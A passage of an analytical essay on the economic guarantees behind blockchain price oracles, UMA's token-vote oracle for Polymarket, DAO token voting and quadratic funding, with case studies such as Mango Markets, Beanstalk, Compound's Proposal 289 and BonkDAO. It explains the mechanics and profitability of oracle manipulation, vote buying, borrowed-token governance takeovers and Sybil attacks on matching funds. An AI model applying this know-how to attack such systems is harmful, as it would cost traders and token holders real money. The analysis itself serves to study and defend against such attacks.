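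The third version's contracts cannot be altered, so stronger defences would need new contracts. Adams and colleagues suggested using the median price, which an attacker could move only by distorting the price in more than half of the blocks. They also suggested limiting how far the recorded price can change in one step, though it would then follow real market changes more slowly.

*Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi, 2026) proves related results about combining prices from several pools. For a weighted median, weighting each pool by its reserves makes the cheapest manipulation as expensive as possible. For a weighted average, this is guaranteed only for small distortions. Once a pool's price passes three times its true level, each further increase costs less, so one extreme price can move the average a long way. These theorems also assume the outside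 price is fixed.

There is little evidence that validators have exploited consecutive blocks in this way. *Does multi-block MEV exist?* (2025) quotes an earlier analysis of the first months of proof of stake, which called its results "preliminary and non-conclusive". *Galaxy Era* (2025) reports that the longest run of blocks by the same validator and builder was 11, in March 2024. The validator was Lido, a staking pool with many separate operators, so even this run may not have given one person control. In October 2026, *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026) still described strategies that span several blocks as "not yet exploited at scale".

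Some lenders switched oracles without waiting for an attack. *TWAP oracle extension to mitigate the risk of oracle manipulation under PoS* notes that the lending program Euler moved several markets from TWAPs to Chainlink. Müller and colleagues report that most oracles in use now combine data from outside the blockchain. This avoids the problem of consecutive blocks, but users have to trust the people who supply the data. These oracles also leave out many minor tokens, whose prices are often the easiest to move. *ACon²* says such tokens are unattractive for Chainlink's operators to cover.

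### Mango Markets

Prices from outside an exchange are a good defence only if the outside market is hard to move. Mango Markets, a trading and lending program on the Solana blockchain, lost about $110 million in October 2022 because the outside market it relied on was easy to move. The trader Avraham Eisenberg held a large position on Mango whose value depended on the price of MNGO, the platform's own thinly traded token. His purchases of MNGO on other platforms drove up its price, and he borrowed against the resulting paper profit. He needed neither a flash loan nor control of any blocks.

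The oracle accurately reported MNGO's trading price, but Mango wrongly treated that price as independent of the person borrowing against it. Mango had no proof that a borrower could not move the price. The theorems about automated market makers would not have supplied one, because they assume that no trader can move the outside price.

Eisenberg later returned about $67 million under an agreement with Mango's token holders. He maintained that his trades were lawful because the platform's code permitted them. American prosecutors charged him in January 2023, and in April 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (TRM Labs, *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*, 2025).

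On 23 May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three of Eisenberg's convictions over Mango. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had not connected the trading closely enough to New York, where they brought the case, according to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025). He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show that Eisenberg had made a false statement to Mango. The ruling did not declare the trades lawful, and Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that prosecutors were free to pursue the two commodities charges again.

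The judge accepted only part of the argument that the code allowed what Eisenberg did. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that a platform's software can help to define what its users should expect of one another. But the court did not accept this as an excuse for his alleged manipulation of MNGO on other platforms, and it considered how those trades affected the wider market.

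### Incidents in 2025

The weakness behind Mango's loss appeared again in March 2025 at Hyperliquid, a derivatives exchange that runs its own blockchain. A trader's failed position left the exchange's shared fund holding a large bet against JELLY, a small token, while purchases elsewhere drove the token's price up. The fund's paper loss passed $10 million. Hyperliquid's validators then voted to close the market and overrode the exchange's own price feed, settling the contracts at a much lower price. This spared the fund, but it meant traders had to trust the validators' judgement as well as the feed.

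The trading platform KiloEx lost about $7 million in April 2025 because faulty access controls let an outsider set the platform's prices directly, without moving any market. The attacker later returned the money.

A third case happened on Binance, an exchange run by a company rather than by smart contracts. During a market crash on 10 October 2025, the token USDe, which is designed to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents there while trading much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued customers' collateral at its own exchange's prices, so it liquidated some customers whose collateral would have been sufficient at the prices elsewhere. It later paid about $283 million to customers who had used USDe and two other tokens as collateral.

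Observers dispute whether anyone deliberately caused USDe's fall on Binance, but the oracle would have failed either way. It relied on arbitrageurs to keep Binance's price in line with other markets, and they did not close the gap in time.

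## Oracles settled by token vote

To settle a bet on an election or a peace treaty, somebody has to compare the news with the wording of the bet and report an answer, because a price feed can't do this. Polymarket is a blockchain-based prediction market where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a false report moves money from one group of traders to another. Polymarket relies on UMA for most of its questions, an oracle in which holders of voting tokens have the final say.

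Few questions reach a token vote. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750, and the answer stands unless another person posts an equal bond to dispute it. On most of Polymarket's contracts, the first dispute cancels the proposal and starts a new round, and a second dispute can send the outcome to the token holders (Nechepurenko, 2026, *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*). They stake their tokens, vote in secret and reveal their votes afterwards. An answer needs 65% of the vote to win. Voters who sided with the majority earn a reward, and the others lose part of their stake.

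### The price of half the votes

UMA's early documentation offered an "economic guarantee". UMA accepted that anyone could corrupt a blockchain oracle "for a price" and aimed to keep that price above what an attacker could earn from it.

The cost of corruption was the price of 51% of the voting tokens. The profit from corruption was a sum over all the contracts that used the oracle. Each contract had to register with UMA and report the most that an attacker could take from it by controlling the oracle's answers. The guarantee was then

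cost of corruption > profit from corruption

Let M be the market value of all the tokens that take part in votes, and P the total profit. An attacker needs just over half of those tokens, so the condition becomes

M / 2 > P, or M > 2P

This is why the documentation required the participating tokens to be worth more than 200% of the profit. If false answers could divert $40 million, half of the voting tokens had to cost more than $40 million, so all of them had to be worth more than $80 million. Tokens whose owners never vote don't count, because an attacker does not have to outvote them.

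UMA planned to maintain the inequality by having token holders raise the fees on contracts as P got closer to M / 2. The fees reduced P slightly, because they came out of the contracts' collateral. The Risk Labs Foundation, which supported UMA, used the money to buy and destroy tokens in order to raise the value of the rest. In its documentation, UMA set out to design a mechanism that would maintain the inequality "and prove it will work", but it then described a fee policy, with no theorem that the fees would be large enough. P grows whenever people place more bets, and M depends on what traders think a token is worth.

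The calculation also assumes that a corrupted oracle's tokens become worthless. Suppose M is $80 million and an attacker buys half of the tokens for $40 million. If their price falls by only 20% after the false answer, the attacker can sell them for $32 million, so the attack costs $8 million, a fifth of what the formula gives.

### Gaps that UMA acknowledged

UMA's *Known Issues*, a page of the same early documentation, listed several ways in which the guarantee could fail.

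Anyone could write a contract that paid out according to UMA's answers without registering it, which UMA called "parasitic usage". An attacker could profit from such a contract, and P does not include that profit. UMA considered disguising the answers so that unregistered contracts could not use them. In its example, voters settle on a price of $50, but secret deposits alter the payouts so that an outsider would infer $67. Disguising answers would do little to help Polymarket, where the answer is usually yes or no and everyone can see which shares paid.

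Bribery could make the cost of corruption much lower than the price of the tokens. In UMA's own model, a bribe had to be only slightly more than twice the normal voting reward, because honest voters split the whole reward and each gets double if only half of the votes are honest. If a token cost $2 and the normal reward were 1 cent, an attacker could buy a vote for just over 2 cents instead of the $2 assumed in the guarantee. UMA responded that token holders would vote to raise the reward whenever someone offered a bribe, but they would have to notice the offer and act in time. A later section covers the theory of such bribes.

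People also had to enforce the inequality by hand, because the automatic system that UMA's whitepaper described did not yet exist. Token holders were supposed to watch both quantities and set the fees accordingly, and the foundation collected the fees and bought the tokens.

### What remained of the guarantee in 2025

UMA's *The Economics of Truth*, a blog post of 28 April 2025, repeated the central claim that "when the cost of corruption outweighs the potential reward, lying simply doesn't pay." It gave no figure for the cost or the reward, and it did not mention the sum over registered contracts or the fees and token purchases that were supposed to keep the cost above the reward. It is unclear whether anyone was still maintaining those fees and purchases.

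The post relied more on the voting rewards. It argued that the truth is a Schelling point, meaning that voters would converge on it because each expects the others to do so. This is a weaker guarantee. If Ben expects everyone else to vote truthfully, he does best by voting truthfully too, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium. But if he expects 65% of the votes to go to a false answer, he earns the reward by voting for it too and loses stake by refusing. The rewards depend on agreement with the majority, and the vote includes no check on whether the majority is right.

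In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 3,029 Polymarket markets disputed before June 2026. They compared each market's open interest, the total value of outstanding bets, with the value of the tokens staked in UMA at the time. In 24 markets, open interest exceeded the stake needed to control the vote. UMA's original condition would have failed at those moments too, because it compared only half of the voting tokens with the profit from all contracts together. Open interest somewhat overstates the danger, since an attacker would have to own every share on the false side to collect all of it.

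### The Ukraine minerals market

A month before UMA's post, its voters had approved an answer that Polymarket itself considered premature. About $7 million had been traded on whether Ukraine would agree before April 2025 to a deal giving the United States access to its minerals. Between 24 and 25 March the implied chance of "yes" rose from 9% to 100%, according to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution* (2025), and the market paid out on "yes" although Ukraine had not officially agreed. A share bought at 9 cents paid $1. The two countries signed an agreement on 30 April, after the bet's deadline.

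Many social media posts alleged that one large holder had cast about 5 million tokens in the vote, a quarter of the total, from three accounts. A CoinDesk article, *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack*, instead focused on BornTooLate.eth, an account with about 1.3 million tokens that was one of the five largest stakers. Both holdings were far below 65% of the vote, so many other tokens must have been cast the same way.

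Those voters may have honestly read the question differently, or they may have expected the large holder's side to win and wanted the reward. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2026), in *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets*, cite this market when they warn that people may be afraid to vote for the truth once large holders have visibly backed something else. Secret ballots only partly prevent this, because UMA's voters debate disputes in online chat rooms before voting.

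It is also unclear who gained. CoinDesk found no sign that any participant made a large profit from the vote. That is evidence against a planned attack, although a trader could have spread bets over many accounts.

Critics such as Web3 Is Going Just Great blamed a large holder for swaying the result. UMA's supporters denied that there had been a governance attack and defended how the oracle had worked (cryptonewz, 2025). Polymarket called the episode unprecedented and conceded that the market had resolved too soon, since nobody had confirmed a deal. But according to a later cryptonewz report, it denied that this was a "market failure" requiring refunds. It promised clearer rules and asked users for ideas.

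If nobody profited from corrupting the vote, the episode does not contradict UMA's inequality, which guarantees only that corruption is unprofitable. Traders who held "no" shares still lost their money. The guarantee does not cover wrong answers that result from voters being careless or copying one another.

### Ambiguous questions

A vote is corrupted when voters reject the answer the evidence supports, but disputes also arise because the question has no clear answer. In June 2026 the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz for 60 days, and Polymarket had about $345 million in bets on a peace deal between them. Yang (2026), in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, reports that the rules required an agreement stating that the fighting had ended or would permanently stop, and excluded temporary ceasefires.

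Someone proposed "yes", and UMA token holders objected that nobody had signed anything and that 60 days was not permanent. Traders on the other side cited Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, who had described the agreement as an immediate and permanent end to military operations. Anyone could check whether the parties had signed, but whether the agreement was "permanent" depended on how much weight a voter gave Sharif's description. Trading continued during the dispute, so people could also bet on how the vote would go.

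Liu and colleagues describe another dispute, over a market about Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin. Strategy sold bitcoin in May, before the market's deadline, but disclosed the sale only afterwards. Traders sued Polymarket over the "no" ruling. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reported a lawsuit in July alleging that Polymarket's settlement process was open to manipulation.

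The cost-of-corruption formula is of little use in such cases, because it compares the cost of producing a false answer with the profit from it. Ambiguity can also hide corruption. A voter who owns "yes" shares can choose the reading that pays out on them, and nobody can prove that the vote was dishonest. UMA does not require voters to identify themselves or disclose their bets. In 2025, traders made such accusations after UMA's voters decided that the dark jacket, shirt and trousers Volodymyr Zelenskyy wore to a NATO summit were not a suit. Over $200 million had been traded on that question. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur rejected the claims of manipulation.

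Better wording would presumably prevent some disputes, but it is hard to tell in advance which questions need it. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave four language models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had ended in dispute. The best model picked out the disputed ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better. Wen and colleagues concluded that disputes depend mostly on what happens after the rules are written.

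### Disputes and voting power in ordinary use

Controversial votes are a small part of UMA's work. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes across 159,447 proposals for Polymarket questions up to 30 November 2025, a rate of about 1%. UMA reported a similar figure in April 2025, with 98.6% of requests settled without dispute.

I don't think UMA's figure shows that honesty is the most profitable strategy, although UMA presented it as evidence of this. Most questions have an obvious answer, and a proposer who lies about a football score will probably lose the bond to the first person who notices. The 2024 American presidential market is better evidence, because it attracted over $3.6 billion by UMA's count and nobody disputed the result. But an attacker would also have had to consider that Polymarket's contracts let its administrators pause a question and settle it by hand.

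Most disputes are routine as well. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 past UMA votes. Voters decided that the proposal had come too early in 54% of them, that the answer was "yes" in 25%, and that it was "no" in 19%. The rest were recorded as unknown. A second dispute typically added about three or four days before settlement.

Checking whether the voters were right is harder. Wen and colleagues asked language models to settle 259 disputed markets using only information from before UMA's decision. The best model agreed with UMA on 232 of them, or 89.58%. This suggests most of the votes were defensible, but the 27 disagreements could reflect mistakes by the model or the voters, or questions with no clear answer.

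A few wallets hold most of the votes. Rahman and colleagues found that the five largest wallets had 45.6% of the votes and the largest 13 had more than 65%, enough to pass any answer. A Bloomberg analysis cited in reports on the Iran dispute found that nine wallets held over half of the voting tokens. One person may control several wallets, so the number of people could be even smaller.

The inequality measures the cost of buying votes on the market, but thirteen holders who already had 65% would not need to buy anything. If they agreed on a false answer, they would lose only the drop in their tokens' value, and they could profit from bets on Polymarket. Rahman and colleagues add that a fall in the token's price would make the next attack cheaper. They also note that formal proofs for deployed oracle votes remain rare. Theorists have designed voting schemes with truthfulness guarantees, but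 these are complicated to run and vulnerable to Sybil identities, and they can fail when all the voters rely on the same source.

### Restricting who may propose

In its April 2025 post, UMA praised its oracle for having no "privileged set of data providers". By August, Polymarket had begun using a new version of UMA's contract that can restrict proposals to a list of approved accounts. OpenZeppelin (2025), a security firm that audited the contract, says that administrators control the default list and can set a different one for an individual question. They can also change the bond and the time allowed for disputes, and the most senior administrator can replace the contract's code. In its analysis, OpenZeppelin assumes that all the administrators act in the interest of the protocol and its users.

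Disputes were less common under the new contract. By Nechepurenko's counts, people disputed 144 of 55,132 first proposals, or 0.26%, compared with 0.8% to 2.6% on the three main older versions. The restriction may have helped, but the questions and periods also differed, and Nechepurenko could not establish which past requests had enforced a list. Proposing was concentrated, with one account making 66% of the proposals under the new contract in September 2025 and 45% in November.

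Approved proposers can reduce careless or premature answers, but they do not protect the vote. The Ukraine market went wrong at the vote, when token holders accepted an early proposal that somebody had disputed.

### A settlement protocol with a proof

Liu and colleagues also designed a protocol that keeps UMA's proposals, disputes and voting but adds a proved guarantee for the vote. The main differences are that each disputed market must attract enough stake to cover what a cheat could gain from it, and that a trusted reviewer can later confiscate the stake of anyone who voted for a false answer.

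Let π be the most that anyone could gain from a false answer, α the share of votes needed to control the result, and W the stake that voters commit to the market. The protocol lets the vote go ahead only if

W ≥ π / α

If cheating could earn $650,000 and controlling the result takes 65% of the vote, voters must commit at least $1 million in total. Anyone who controls the result then has at least $650,000 to lose.

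Voters may commit the same money to several markets, so a second condition is necessary. Suppose Anna has $1 million and is the only voter in two markets, and cheating in each could earn $600,000. Each market needs about $923,000 of stake, so each passes the test on its own. But Anna could corrupt both, gain $1.2 million and lose only her $1 million. The protocol prevents this by dividing each market's required stake among its voters in proportion to their commitments and requiring that no voter's total across markets exceed the money they have. Anna's total would be about $1.85 million, so the protocol would postpone one of the votes.

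The proof that cheating cannot be profitable divides a group's gain π from corrupting a market among its members, in proportion to the stake each one used. The group must have used at least αW, so the share of a member who used stake a is at most πa / (αW). The first condition makes this no larger than a. The second condition keeps the total of a member's shares from all corrupted markets within that member's total stake. Each member therefore loses at least as much as their share of the gain, so the group cannot profit.

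Voters also need a reason to take part, since checking the evidence takes time. Liu and colleagues proved that suitable rewards can make participation an equilibrium, and then simulated the rewards for past Polymarket disputes. When checking cost voters $1 on average, a reward of about $120 was enough for 99% of the markets that had sufficient stake. When checking cost $4, the required reward rose to about $480, still less than one forfeited $750 bond. The 24 markets with too little stake would go straight to the reviewer.

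The theorem requires knowing π, which Liu and colleagues estimate from the market's open interest. That estimate leaves out bets elsewhere that depend on the same answer, which is the same problem as UMA's unregistered contracts. The model also assumes that voters who take part learn the correct answer, and it excludes ambiguous questions because no one could fairly confiscate stake over them. The guarantee would therefore not cover the Iran dispute, however much stake backed the vote.

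The largest assumption is that somebody will appeal every manipulated result in time and that the reviewer will judge it correctly. A reviewer who had bets on the outcome, or accepted a bribe, could leave the cheats unpunished. Trusting a reviewer with a few appeals is still easier than trusting one with every question, and voters who expect a competent review have a reason to vote truthfully even when they think the majority won't. The reviewer would not reverse a payout, but could use the confiscated stake to compensate the traders who lost. In the Ukraine case, Polymarket agreed that the market had resolved too soon, but UMA's rules gave Polymarket no confiscated stake to use for compensation.

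## Token voting and quadratic funding

UMA's token holders rule on questions of fact. In a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) such as Arbitrum's, token holders control a project's money and code. Anyone with enough tokens can propose a change, and the holders vote on it, usually with one vote per token. In many DAOs, a smart contract then carries out any proposal that passes, whether it sets a new interest rate or transfers the entire treasury.

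### The claim behind token voting

The usual argument for token voting is that token holders bear the consequences of their votes. If Anna owns 10% of the tokens and a bad decision would cut their total value by $50 million, she would lose $5 million, so she should vote against it. Designers have generally claimed this guarantee without deriving it from stated assumptions.

A rough version of the missing calculation shows how little it covers. Let s be the share of the tokens that a voter owns, D the fall in the tokens' total value if a proposal passes, and G the voter's private gain from it. The voter does best to support the proposal whenever

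G > s × D

Suppose the proposal sends the whole treasury to the voter, and the tokens lose exactly as much value as the treasury does. Then G equals D, and the theft pays for anyone who owns less than all of the tokens. Ownership discourages decisions that hurt everybody, but it doesn't discourage a holder from taking what belongs to the others. (Sharing the treasury out in proportion is different. The holders of DigixDAO did this when its treasury was worth more than all its tokens.)

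A voter who borrows tokens has no stake, so s is zero, because the lender bears any fall in the price. A voter's s can also be negative, as with the trader described in *Slaying the Dragon*, a 2025 survey of DAOs, who bets on the price falling and then votes for something harmful.

Protection therefore depends on other holders voting against a bad proposal. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch et al., 2024) measured turnout in 26 DAOs and found that only 5% of the token supply voted on average. Most of these DAOs count only tokens assigned to a delegate before voting begins, so a holder who hears about a bad proposal too late cannot help defeat it. In half of the 28 incidents the paper collected, someone used control of a large number of tokens.

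### Voting with other people's tokens

Steem, a blockchain for social media, elected its block producers by token vote. In February 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought Steemit, the company that ran Steem's main website and owned about a fifth of the tokens. The block producers feared a takeover and changed the software so that those tokens could not be used to vote. On 2 March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex voted with tokens their customers had deposited, and candidates friendly to Sun replaced the 20 leading producers. Each holder could vote for up to 30 candidates, with full weight for each, so a narrow majority was enough to win every seat.

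Binance and Huobi later withdrew their votes and said they had not understood what they were supporting. Many of Steem's users left for Hive, a copy of the blockchain. In May, Steem's new producers seized tokens worth about $5 million from 64 accounts, many of them belonging to opponents. The assumption that voters would also bear the losses failed because the exchanges were voting with their customers' savings.

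On 17 April 2022, an attacker used a flash loan of about $1 billion to obtain two-thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, which issued a token meant to be worth one dollar. The attacker then passed a proposal that took effect at once under an emergency rule. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. The attacker controlled the vote for a single transaction and had no reason to care what Beanstalk's tokens were worth afterwards.

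Many DAOs guard against flash loans by making people wait between proposing and voting. An ordinary loan can outlast that delay. In early 2022, MakerDAO's community suspected that Justin Sun had borrowed a large number of its tokens to sway a vote. After people noticed, he returned the tokens without voting.

A stronger defence gives votes only to people who lock up their tokens. *The On-Chain and Off-Chain Mechanisms of DAO-to-DAO Voting* (2026) describes the aim as aligning holders' short-term interests with the DAO's long-term goals. Nine of the DAOs in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) rely solely on a version in which voting power shrinks as the remaining lock-up gets shorter. Lock-ups make borrowing tokens expensive, but s × D is still a fraction of D.

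### Proposals that voters did not inspect

On 20 May 2023, honest voters in Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, approved an attacker's proposal that looked almost identical to one they had accepted before. The attacker had added a function that could delete the approved code. After the vote, the attacker deleted the code, put different code in its place and took control of the governance system. The attacker then withdrew about 483,000 of the project's own tokens, worth roughly $2 million at the time.

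Those voters may all have wanted to protect the value of their tokens. But the argument for token voting also depends on their knowing what they are voting for, and the code that ran was not the code they had approved. Beanstalk's attacker had disguised the proposal more simply, by describing it as a donation to Ukraine.

Nobody was monitoring governance proposals at Synthetify, a project on the Solana blockchain. Over two months in 2023, an attacker filed more than 20 meaningless proposals to see whether anyone would respond, and only the attacker voted on them. The attacker then hid a theft in another proposal, which passed unopposed.

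### Compound's Proposal 289

Compound is a large lending program on Ethereum. In July 2024 a trader known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys asked its DAO to put 499,000 COMP tokens from its treasury into the group's own investment product for a year. The tokens, worth about $24 million, were 5% of the treasury's COMP. Two earlier versions of the proposal had failed. Proposal 289 passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024).

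*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) traced where the winning votes came from. Over four months, 29 addresses had collected 563,790 COMP from four exchanges and borrowed another 118,089 through Compound. Members of Compound's forum suspected the group of holding about 325,000, less than half the true total. About 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, which left opponents little time to respond. Some had probably expected the third attempt to fail like the first two.

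Critics called this an attack. Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin, which advised Compound on security, had warned that it could count as one if the group kept trying to take funds against the will of all other delegates. OpenZeppelin later listed the episode under "Governance Attack Prevention". The trading firm Wintermute objected that, to get its money back, the DAO would have to vote for a withdrawal and then trust the Golden Boys to carry it out.

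Humpy replied that the phrase "steal funds" was misleading. The proposal, *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), limited the group to a few actions, including investing, withdrawing and converting the rewards, and directed those rewards back to Compound. The group had acquired tokens available to anyone, voted before the deadline and won a majority. One person named as a signatory for the Golden Boys said he had not known about the vote, though he described the group, based on past dealings, as "self-serving but good actors".

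The price of COMP fell by nearly 7% after the vote. Within days the Golden Boys agreed to cancel the proposal in return for work on a plan to share Compound's income with token holders, so the treasury lost nothing. Compound's voters later gave a trusted party the power to veto proposals.

The group did have a large stake in COMP. At the price implied by the proposal, the tokens it had bought were worth about $27 million, more than it was asking to manage, and a 7% fall would have cost it about $1.9 million. By Humpy's account, token voting was working as intended. But a majority assembled in secret and revealed half an hour before the deadline is hard to describe as the considered view of Compound's owners. No theorem can settle whether the vote worked, because nobody had stated what kind of outcome it was supposed to guarantee.

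### Takeovers in 2026

Later cases were less ambiguous. On 6 July 2026 an attacker drained the treasury of BonkDAO, which governs a joke cryptocurrency. QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026) reports that the attacker spent about $4.4 million on just over 1% of the tokens in circulation, enough to reach the minimum number of votes required (the quorum). The program transferred about $21.2 million in the same transaction that closed the vote. The attacker therefore received the whole treasury with an s of about 0.01. The stolen BONK tokens may have sold for less than $21.2 million, because their price dropped by more than 9%.

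An attack cost even less at Neutron, a blockchain whose developers had mostly stopped working on it. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* (2026) reports that an attacker spent $20,200 on tokens in September and gained control of programs holding $9.5 million. The attacker took $1.8 million before validators halted two blockchains to protect the rest.

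Delays and vetoes do not always prevent losses. Term Finance, a lending market, lost an estimated $8.5 million in August, even though its rules imposed a seven-day wait and let lenders veto proposals (The Block, *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million*, 2026).

Vetoes have a better record elsewhere. Pahari and colleagues reviewed Feichtinger's 28 incidents and counted ten in which somebody acquired tokens to seize control. Five of those attempts failed, and in all five a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. One of the successful attacks hit a DAO whose vetoer did nothing. Of 48 large DAOs they examined, 15 had no party with this power. Adding one is a reasonable trade, but it means relying on somebody's judgement instead of the voters' incentives, which gives up much of the purpose of token voting.

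Some simpler rules deal only with late votes. A few DAOs extend voting when a proposal reaches quorum near the deadline, and the staking pool Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day of voting. Pahari and colleagues think either rule would probably have defeated Proposal 289.

### Markets for votes

A buyer can also rent votes. On Paladin Lending, holders put tokens into a pool and collect fees from people who use the votes. Renters need no collateral because they never hold the tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues found in 2024 that Paladin's pools were too small to support an attack on their own. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) cites another marketplace, Votium, as active. It adds that the law increasingly permits vote buying among company shareholders, and so may permit it in DAOs.

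LobbyFi sells votes one proposal at a time, by auction or at a fixed price. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* (2025) reports that in April 2025 a customer paid 5 ether, about $10,000, for the votes of 19.3 million Arbitrum tokens. The tokens were worth over $6.5 million, so the votes cost about 0.15% of the price of the tokens. The customer used the votes to support a candidate for an oversight committee whose members would earn nearly $100,000 over a year.

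Lock-ups do little against this kind of trade. The renter decides how to vote, while the owner keeps the tokens locked and bears all the risk that their price will fall. Votium, for example, pays people for votes attached to locked tokens.

In *DAO Discussion*, a forum thread among Arbitrum's members, one participant argued that a ban on vote buying was not viable because holders can delegate their tokens to anyone. Others suggested requiring holders to lock their tokens before an election, or automatically casting votes against whatever the buyer supported. In January 2026 Buterin called voting by token holders inefficient and vulnerable to capture, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026).

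### Quadratic voting and quadratic funding

Quadratic voting is meant to limit the power of large holders by giving each holder votes equal to the square root of their tokens. Somebody with 100 tokens gets 10 votes. But if that person splits the tokens evenly across 100 accounts, each account gets one vote, for a total of 100. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) is about how such Sybil identities restore one-token-one-vote.

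The same square root appears in quadratic funding, a method of paying for public goods such as free software. Unlike token voting, it came with a theorem. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed that people donate to the projects they like and a sponsor tops up the donations. If the donations to a project are c₁, c₂ and so on, its total funding is

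F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Under quadratic funding, nine donors who give $1 each raise (9 × 1)² = $81, of which the sponsor pays $72. A single donor who gives $9 raises (√9)² = $9, and the sponsor pays nothing.

The subsidy is meant to overcome free-riding. Suppose another dollar for a piece of software would be worth 20 cents to each of nine users, or $1.80 in total. None of them will spend a dollar to get 20 cents back. Under quadratic funding, if each has already given $1, an extra cent from one of them adds about 9 cents to the total. That is worth 1.8 cents to the donor, who therefore gains by giving more.

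In general, a small extra donation from donor i raises the funding by √F / √cᵢ times its size. Write vᵢ for what one more dollar of funding is worth to that donor. The donor keeps giving until the benefit equals the cost, at which point

vᵢ = √cᵢ / √F

The proof then sums this equation over all donors. The square roots of the donations sum to √F, so the right-hand sides sum to 1. The last dollar of funding is therefore worth one dollar to the donors as a group, which is the condition for the optimal level of funding.

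This is an equilibrium result, since each donor's best donation depends on what the others give. Buterin and colleagues assumed that donors are selfish, choose independently and ignore the cost of the subsidy. They also assumed that each project's value to a donor rises smoothly with its funding, with diminishing returns, and doesn't depend on other projects. Above all, they assumed that the organisers can verify who each donor is.

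The basic formula also needs a sponsor with unlimited money. To fit a limited budget, Buterin and colleagues combined quadratic funding, weighted by α, with ordinary unmatched donations, weighted by 1 − α. When α is 0.1, funding for a project with many supporters stops growing while another dollar would still be worth about $10 to them. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) examined how much such limits reduce efficiency.

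### One donor under several names

The formula shows why every donor has to be a different person. If somebody splits a donation of D dollars equally among n accounts, the funding is

(n × √(D / n))² = n × D

Under quadratic funding, a person who donates $9 from one account gets $9 for their project. If they split the same $9 evenly across nine accounts, the project gets $81. If the donor secretly keeps the project's money, the extra $72 is profit, and each additional account brings in another $9 without any additional donation.

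A smaller α reduces this profit but doesn't remove it. Buterin and colleagues considered a fraudster who gives x dollars from each of 20 accounts when α is 0.1. They calculated that the fraudster would pay 20x and receive 40x, and that fraud is profitable only with more than 1/α accounts, which is ten here. Their calculation leaves out the unmatched part of their formula, which returns another 18x. With that included, the fraudster receives 58x, and fraud is profitable with just two accounts.

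Collusion between real people is harder to sustain. In another example from Buterin and colleagues, 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project, which receives $1 million and shares it equally, so each member gains $9,000. A member who secretly gives nothing gains $9,801, which is $801 more than by donating. If everyone reasons this way, the collusion fails. But Buterin and colleagues warn that this protection fails if the ring can monitor its members, and on a blockchain anyone can see who donated.

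The theorem can also fail when donors are honest. The formula assumes that people who benefit from the same project can't coordinate, so it adds a subsidy to make up for the donations they would withhold. Friends who already take each other's interests into account withhold less, so the subsidy gives their project too much money.

### Gitcoin's defences

Gitcoin, a platform that pays for open-source software, has used quadratic funding since 2019. Its organisers had an advantage over BonkDAO's because the theorem behind quadratic funding came with conditions they could check. Buterin and colleagues had written that if organisers could not control fraud, the mechanism "simply cannot get off the ground". Nobody had derived a comparable condition for token voting, such as a limit on the treasury's size relative to the votes cast.

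The condition was hard to meet even though it was known. Gitcoin has asked donors to connect other accounts and credentials to show that they are real and unique, and it has left donations from suspicious accounts out of the matching calculation. The number of accounts it catches depends on how strict the test is as well as how much fraud there is. That number includes some honest donors and misses any convincing fakes.

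Some donors also received a payoff from outside the funding round. In 2022 Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, gave free tokens to addresses that had donated through Gitcoin. After that, a person could reasonably open many accounts and donate $1 from each in the hope of another giveaway, without caring which projects received the money. Even if such donors aren't stealing from the matching fund, their donations violate the proof's assumption that people give according to how much they value the projects.

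Gitcoin's other main defence changes the formula. The sponsor's contribution can be written as a sum over pairs of donors, in which donors i and j add 2 × √(cᵢ × cⱼ). Nine donors of $1 form 36 pairs, each worth $2, which gives the $72 in the earlier example. Gitcoin has used versions that pay less for pairs who often support the same projects. This reduces the match from one person's many accounts, which tend to behave alike, and from rings and groups of friends.

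Nine strangers who rely on the same three pieces of software will also look alike. Under the original theorem, those projects deserve the full match, but the revised formula gives them less.

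## Bribery of miners, validators and voters

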